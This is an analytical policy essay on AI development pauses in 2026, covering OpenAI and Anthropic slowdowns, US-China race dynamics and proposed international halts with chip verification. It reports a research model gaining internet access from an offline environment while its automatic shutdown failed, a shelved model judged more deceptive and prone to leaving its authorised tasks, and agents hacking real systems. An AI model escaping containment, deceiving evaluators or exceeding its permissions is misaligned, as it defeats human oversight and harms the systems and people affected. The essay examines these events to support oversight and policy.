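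The Trump administration is also suspicious. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, was open to "creative solutions" but promised to crack down on unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, by October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging".

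The companies could answer some of this suspicion by submitting a limited, specific plan for a business review, such as a pause that starts when an independent auditor finds a defined danger and ends automatically after 60 days. Approval would give them some protection from federal enforcement. A refusal would be much better evidence that Congress needs to act than their lawyers' private warnings.

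## Slowdowns that have already happened

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down more than once without waiting for a law or an agreement with each other. Each company decided what to pause and when to start again.

### OpenAI's August pause

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards for completing tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" tier for hacking ability.

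The pause covered the newest models OpenAI intended to release. Right after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, and it reviewed each type of work before allowing it again. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which shows that a company can give safety research priority when it restarts.

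OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives a figure only for monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it covers. The technology journalist Heath (2026) notes that this is not 20 percent of everything OpenAI runs internally, though he still calls it substantial. He suspects that a publicly traded company would have faced a strong market reaction.

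The Astra finding was the first real test of OpenAI's pledge to pause development at the "critical" tier until it had better controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that tier. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had released the model by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for it had led the company to stop new sign-ups for its $200 subscription.

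OpenAI kept its pledge only if the pledge is read generously. It paused some work and added controls before going further, but it continued some training of Astra throughout. The company also judged for itself whether the model was critical, and about three and a half weeks after first suspecting this, it confirmed that it was.

Outsiders could not follow the pause as it happened. OpenAI announced it afterwards and did not reply when reporters asked when it had begun, according to the Australian newspaper Shepparton News.

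### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got limited internet access from a training environment that should have been offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's August procedure gave staff 30 minutes to either show that such an alert was false or pause the activity, so they took about five times as long as allowed.

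OpenAI then paused more broadly than it had in August, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models and no longer running them with tools. The company said it would resume after confirming that its fixes worked and completing more tests in which people tried to break them. It would not resume training the model that had got online, and planned a new run with better alignment instead, which probably meant giving up much of the compute it had already used.

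The end of the September pause depended on repairs and tests, which was better than a fixed date, but OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, and announced this on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI restarted too early if those vulnerabilities were still open on 1 October, and if it had already fixed them, it could have asked the evaluators to confirm the fixes before restarting.

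Three days before the restart, OpenAI proposed a stricter standard. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", meaning that nobody should expect them yet. If OpenAI had published even a redacted version of the documents for the October restart, outsiders could have seen how close it came to its own standard.

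### A shelved model and new procedures

OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

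It is encouraging that a test result was enough to stop a commercial release before the model had harmed any customers. But shelving a release doesn't slow research unless the company also stops using the model internally. The setback was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the procedures that came out of these episodes:

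- **Research.** Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.
- **Internal use.** A model has to pass a review before staff can use it, and OpenAI monitors it closely afterwards.
- **Release.** The model needs another review before customers get it, and further safeguards against misuse.

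The 35-second limit would have helped in September only if someone had given the order to stop. If staff had given it as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the model would have stopped within about 19 minutes of getting online. Instead, it ran for up to two hours and 48 minutes. Most of the delay came after people knew about the problem, so a clear duty to stop the model is at least as important as a fast switch.

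Two days before publishing the procedures, OpenAI had named its first embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce was a fairly brave choice, because in September it had reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI tried to break into a US Education Department website. The evaluators arrived more than six weeks after the October restart. They will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but that does not in itself give them a vote on the next restart.

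### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Firstpost reported.

A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated this reasoning with hypothetical numbers. If advanced AI has an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic in the race, but only a 60 percent chance if Anthropic leaves the race to others, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

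The bet changes if stopping might persuade rivals to stop too. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 percent, and rivals would join with probability q. If Anthropic stops for good, the chance of a good outcome is 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q). This is better than 80 percent only if q is above two-thirds, which is hard to believe.

But Anthropic could also stop for a few months and resume if nobody joined, as Irving suggests. If the lost time lowered the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 79 percent, the overall chance with a trial pause would be 0.9q + 0.79(1 − q), and trying would be worthwhile if q is above about 9 percent. Kaplan's argument is much stronger against a permanent stop than against a trial pause. How much a failed trial would reduce the chance of a good outcome is an open question, and Anthropic can estimate it better than its critics can.

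Amodei defends staying near the front by arguing that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead also pushes the others to build superintelligence faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can still improve others' practices from behind, though less powerfully. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the trade-off, but Mowshowitz thinks even the practices at the "top" are far from adequate, so spreading them isn't worth the extra speed.

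### The pauses Anthropic made anyway

Anthropic still paused some work after dropping the promise. After the three hacking incidents it disclosed in July, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by 1 September, but some of the high-risk work had not.

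Anthropic revealed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI announced one. In mid-August, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were solid enough not to need a slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Given the dates, it had probably already paused some training by then. Anyone comparing the two companies that month would have thought only OpenAI had paused any training.

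Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, welcomed both companies' pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

On 30 November Amodei revealed another slowdown at Anthropic. The company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails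 in new essay*).

Concern inside the companies may have contributed to the delay. VandeHei and Allen report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest models are now too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, so the fear of investors that Heath described evidently doesn't rule out a delay of this size.

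One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and moved its chips to the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a public deception. That is plausible if the claim is outright false, but less so if the company is describing a normal gap between runs as a sacrifice. The METR team at Anthropic's offices could largely answer the question by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with how it used its chips.

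### The cryptography request

In the cryptography case, the government asked for a pause and the companies decided whether to agree. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to protect private data for decades. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

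A few days later The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had already told the government about the weaknesses they had found.

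*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Restricting access is quick and lets researchers keep looking for weaknesses that others might find, but it does little if another developer's model finds the same attack. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

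The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging when such research should stop. It protects American communications but breaks foreign codes, so it could gain from keeping a weakness secret. That doesn't make its request wrong, but an independent body would be better at weighing the public's interest in repairing the encryption. In June the government used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models within hours. This time it reportedly made a request, and the companies gave the public no date or condition for lifting their restrictions.

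### Cost, effect and rivals

| Case | What started it | Who decided | What it restricted | Outside scrutiny | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks | METR and Redwood studied the attack | OpenAI's judgement |
| Anthropic, summer | Three incidents | Anthropic | Hacking tests and riskier training for up to several weeks | METR agreed to review the incidents | Anthropic's judgement, in stages |
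| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models for 11 days | METR and Redwood reported vulnerabilities three weeks after the restart | OpenAI's own checks of its fixes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI | One release | Press reports | A successor in November |
| Anthropic, November | A higher internal standard | Anthropic | Pre-training of one model for at least six weeks | METR staff on site | Due in January unless extended |
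| Cryptography | Attacks found by AI | The companies, after an NSA request | Access to the findings | The government knew of the findings | No announced end |

Nobody outside the companies can say how much these pauses slowed AI development. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, but they covered different work, and other research continued during at least the first. A company may also make up lost time later. To measure the effect, evaluators would need the schedule from before each pause and a record of how the company used its staff and chips during it, and neither company has published these.

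The pauses are also weak evidence that one company's restraint encourages another's. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer, and some people in the industry credited the July letter. But both companies had just discovered that their models were breaking into real systems, which would explain the timing even if neither influenced the other.

A company that accepts a delay of a few weeks might not accept a year-long one, because it could lose its customers and its best researchers. Anthropic's six-week delay probably also hurt it less than such a delay normally would, since OpenAI had lost time to its own safety problems that autumn. None of the pauses bound competitors, so Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers could continue at full speed.

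## How far one country can slow while others continue

An American law to slow AI development would not bind Chinese developers. If the United States slows down alone, China will eventually catch up. People disagree about how long that would take and how much it would matter.

### The objection

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes him, argues for testing that assumption through talks. President Trump agrees with Bessent. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

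Amodei wants to slow AI development but argues that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. He expects the Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided those risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

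If Amodei is right, a slowdown longer than a country's lead could be worse than no slowdown. Less careful developers would build the dangerous systems first, and an authoritarian government would control those systems. The country that slowed might also never regain its lead, because if AI speeds up its own development, whichever country is ahead may keep pulling further ahead.

A treaty might not help either. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements but uses its power to avoid their burdens. The institute therefore expects AI rules to hold back the United States more than China (NIPP, 2026).

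Competition with China is a serious objection to a long slowdown, such as halving the speed of research, but a weak one to ordinary safety rules such as audits or incident reports. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 to 2 percent, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. Losing 2 percent would reduce that advantage to 9.8 to one.

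### How long the lead is

Analysts usually measure the American lead over China by how many months ago an American model could first do what the best Chinese model can do now. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at about four to eight months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

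The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take longer to catch up, about a year, because much of its progress comes from copying. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress stopped, they would soon run out of new things to copy.

None of these figures is exact, because outsiders can compare only released models, and companies in both countries may have better ones. The United States looks further ahead in compute, with estimates that it has nine or ten times as much as China. Anthropic credits the democracies' lead in compute partly to American policy and warns against squandering it. But nine times the compute evidently doesn't give a country a proportionate lead in capability, probably because copying takes far fewer resources than discovery.

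Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks what the United States is supposed to be leading in. One country might have the better model while the other has more factories, robots or drones. He thinks a lead matters only if it gives one side a specific ability that the other cannot counter, such as launching undetectable cyberattacks. This is a good reason not to treat China catching up on a benchmark as an American defeat. With far more chips, American companies might pull ahead again.

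Bauschard also says Amodei worries about AI escaping control at home but assumes it would obey Beijing. This is not quite fair, since Amodei does expect Chinese projects to run alignment risks. A better criticism is that a long American lead has its own dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort.

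### What a six-month lead allows

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and both are developing AI at the same full speed. The United States then slows to a fraction *u* of full speed while China continues at a fraction *c*. The gap closes by *c* − *u* months each month, so China catches up after 6/(*c* − *u*) months.

| US speed | China's speed | China catches up after | US progress lost by then |
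|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 12 months | 6 months |
| Stopped | Half | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 24 months | 12 months |

Under Amodei's limit, if China keeps going at full speed, the United States can delay its own progress by six months in total, however it spreads the delay. If China slows to three-quarters speed because it has less American work to copy, the possible delay doubles to a year.

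The three-quarters figure is an assumption, but it fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need a year to catch up with a halted United States. If the American lead is six months, China would be moving at half its usual speed during that year. If the effect of having less to copy is proportional to the American slowdown, a United States at half speed would reduce China to three-quarters. With a four-month lead, the same estimate would mean that a halt cut China to a third of its usual speed, and with an eight-month lead, to two-thirds.

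Nobody has measured well how much a slowdown in one country would slow AI development in others. In *America First*, the blogger mtslive suggests tracking how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. If the share is high, a slowdown by American companies might work nearly as well as a global one, and much sooner. The blogger admits that this is speculation.

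The example depends on several other assumptions:

- Both countries' speeds stay constant. In reality China might respond by spending more, and AI might speed up research in either country.
- China does not steal an American model or the research behind it.
- Every American developer obeys the limit.
- The United States is willing to use up its whole lead.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because the United States would want to keep some of its lead in reserve. If it returned to full speed with two months of its lead left, it could run at half speed for eight months if China continued at full speed, or 16 months if China ran at three-quarters speed. Officials would also need recent information. If their estimate of China's progress were three months old, a gap closing by half a month each month would have shrunk by another month and a half, leaving two weeks of the two-month reserve.

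When companies slow down voluntarily, their nearest rival may be another American company. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fallback plan for a world without a global pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would stop together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't. If that company is in California and two months behind, the others could stop for only two months, even if they led China by six. A federal law binding all American companies would remove this problem.

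Alexander thinks the companies should use their lead at the last possible moment, when their models can help most with alignment research. He calls the plan dangerous and thinks a global pause offers better odds, but he objects to people who would give up this fallback for a tiny chance of one. His advice makes sense if companies can tell when the last moment has come. The saturated tests and disputed measurements of 2026 suggest they might miss it.

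### Slowing down to protect the lead

The AI Futures Project also argues that slowing down could leave the United States further ahead at the most dangerous levels of capability. American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign state. If they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slow down while quickly improving their security, they might have a smaller lead but keep it.

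Whether this works depends on how likely theft is. Suppose the companies could slow to half speed for six months and use the time to cut the chance of a successful theft to 10 percent. Suppose also that a theft at the end of that period would wipe out any remaining lead. If China continued at full speed, the companies' lead would shrink from six months to three, and their expected lead would be 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 months. If the companies instead stayed at full speed with weak security and a chance *p* of theft, their expected lead would be 6 × (1 − *p*) months. Slowing down gives the larger expected lead only if *p* is above 55 percent. If China slowed to three-quarters speed when the companies slowed, their lead would shrink only to 4.5 months, and slowing down would be better if *p* were above about 33 percent.

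This is plausible for a target as valuable as superhuman AI, though perhaps not for the models of 2026. But the comparison assumes that companies cannot improve security without slowing development. If they could get the same protection by hiring more security staff, slowing down would only shrink their lead. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that there is a trade-off, since moving its research to more secure systems delayed frontier work, but it doesn't show that every security improvement requires a slowdown.

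Better security also does not prevent copying from public products. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that Chinese researchers use American models through overseas proxies, although the companies officially block users in China. A slowdown meant to protect the lead would therefore have to address copying as well as theft. Withholding the newest models from the public would help, but outsiders would then be unable to see what the most advanced models can do.

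### What China has said

The Chinese government rejected Amodei's September essay, calling its warnings "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Beijing's dislike of the proposal is unsurprising, since Amodei had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world.

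Chinese officials have been more open about the danger of losing control of AI. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded, President Xi Jinping said AI must always remain under human control. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those standards cover training as well as release, they could give Beijing a legal basis for slowing its own companies.

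Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

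These statements make Bessent's certainty look premature, but they do not include an offer to slow down. China could take the danger seriously and still decide that catching up was safest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the American story of a race misrepresents what China wants from AI. If so, an agreement may be easier to reach than Bessent thinks, though China's priorities could change as AI becomes more powerful.

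China may also find it easier than the United States to impose limits. According to Tech Policy Press, China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed and available only to approved users. It already reviews AI products before release to control their content, and could adapt that system to check for safety.

In a post from early September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set out conditions for talks with the United States. It said that the two sides must separate real security threats from mere technological competition, and that the United States must show that any rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict models. The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is mostly met, because Washington had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary review.

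Export controls will be harder to settle. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its controls on advanced chips. The controls protect the American lead that makes a slowdown possible, but China sees them as an attempt to hold it back, which gives it reason to suspect that a slowdown has the same purpose.

### The hotline and the summit

Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the Center for American Progress proposed five results for the two governments to aim for:

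1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A shared definition of a genuine security threat that would justify slowing down.
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should openly share research on alignment and control.
5. A joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control of AI.

They achieved the first and part of the third. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly identical words (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Xinhua, China's state news agency, gives the same account (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). None of these texts mentions pacing or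 defines an incident.

US and Chinese economic officials had held preparatory talks in New York on sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. A narrow precedent dates from November 2024, when the two countries agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

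A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese servers, because Washington could quickly explain that the attack was an accident. But officials can explain only what they know. OpenAI took weeks to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, and until then officials would have had nothing to report over a hotline. The other government can also decline the call, as China did in February 2023 when the US defence secretary sought to talk after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

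The fourth proposal may be the most useful of the unmet ones. Alignment research makes other countries' AI safer too, and the Center for American Progress thinks the United States might gain from publishing some of it even if China did not reciprocate. However, companies would have to separate methods that only make models safer from those that also make them more capable.

### The Manchester Compact

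British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to bring more countries into the discussion. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction.

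The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach every country with a leading developer. But G20 declarations are normally non-binding and agreed by consensus, so any one government can weaken the text. None of the compact's four subjects is a limit on the speed of AI development. The compact might still produce common rules for reporting incidents, which the US–China hotline could use.

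### An agreement to halt

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. Training rules would depend on the number of calculations:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
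| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The agreement would limit training to 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24, so nobody could train a model on that scale again. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

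Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10^15 useful calculations per second, together they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years of such progress, the 16 chips could match today's two-year training run in about 27 days. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers.

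Countries that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the project by other means, which could presumably include sabotage or force. The conditions for ending the restrictions would include a years-long record of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong government controls on misuse.

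Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposal does not exist and that the United States would give up its technological lead. The proposal also relies on preventing anyone from training dangerous models. If existing models could automate much of AI research, the coalition would also have to control how people used them, which would be more invasive. That may soon be necessary, given how much AI already contributes to research at the leading companies.

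### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a less restrictive proposal, called Plan A, through a scenario intended as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two countries would track 98.5 percent of AI chips and put them in audited data centres. AI would still advance rapidly in the early 2030s. Development would pause in the mid-2030s, when models were as capable as human geniuses, to allow time for alignment research. Companies would then deploy millions of these models.

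Plan A would also make all AI research public, for much the same reasons that the AI Futures Project wants American companies to publish their safety research. The United States would lose its secrets if it did this alone, but under an agreement China would publish too.

Plan A gives up less of AI's benefits than a decades-long halt, but it requires the two governments to supervise increasingly dangerous systems for years. Whether that is wise depends on questions about alignment on which Amodei and people who want to stop now also disagree.

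### Checks between states

A government can send auditors into a domestic company, protect whistleblowers and punish managers who lie. Under an agreement between countries, the government itself may cheat. It can order staff to keep quiet, tamper with chips before they reach a data centre, and arrest anyone who talks to inspectors.

The AI Futures Project therefore wants stronger hardware checks, such as network taps, which sit on the cables between chips and record some of the traffic. Inspectors can compare this record with the declared work. Each country would have to trust that the other had not altered the taps and that the inspectors were not stealing secrets. The two governments would probably need to build and test the equipment together.

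Developing the verification technology for Plan A would take one to two years. If an emergency came sooner, the AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips until inspectors could tell how the chips were being used. A domestic slowdown is much easier to check because embedded evaluators can do it. This difference is a good reason to begin work on the international equipment before anyone needs it.

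Undeclared compute is the hardest problem. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips and Plan A tracks 98.5 percent of them. The remaining 300,000 chips, running together for 90 days, could do about 2.3 × 10^27 calculations, more than 2,000 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. This supports their argument that the number of missing chips matters more than the percentage missing.

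A single site with 300,000 chips would probably use about 400 megawatts, enough to show up in satellite images and electricity records. Splitting the chips across thirty smaller sites would make them easier to hide but harder to use for one large training run. Scher and colleagues propose combining chip sales records, intelligence, power monitoring and short-notice inspections. Countries could make this easier by starting now to record where new chips go, before an agreement gives anyone a reason to hide them.

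Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even perfect monitoring cannot give either government a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or its relative power change. He adds that many of the systems Plan A needs do not exist yet.

Friedman's objection is especially serious if countries keep their chips. A country with a million H100s that expelled the inspectors could in principle do 10^26 calculations, a hundred times the limit in the proposed halt, in about 28 hours. Preparing such a run would take longer, but other governments might still have only days or weeks to respond. Scher and colleagues note that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could give governments a decade or more of warning. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, but the agreement therefore depends on governments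 being ready to act very quickly against a country that leaves.
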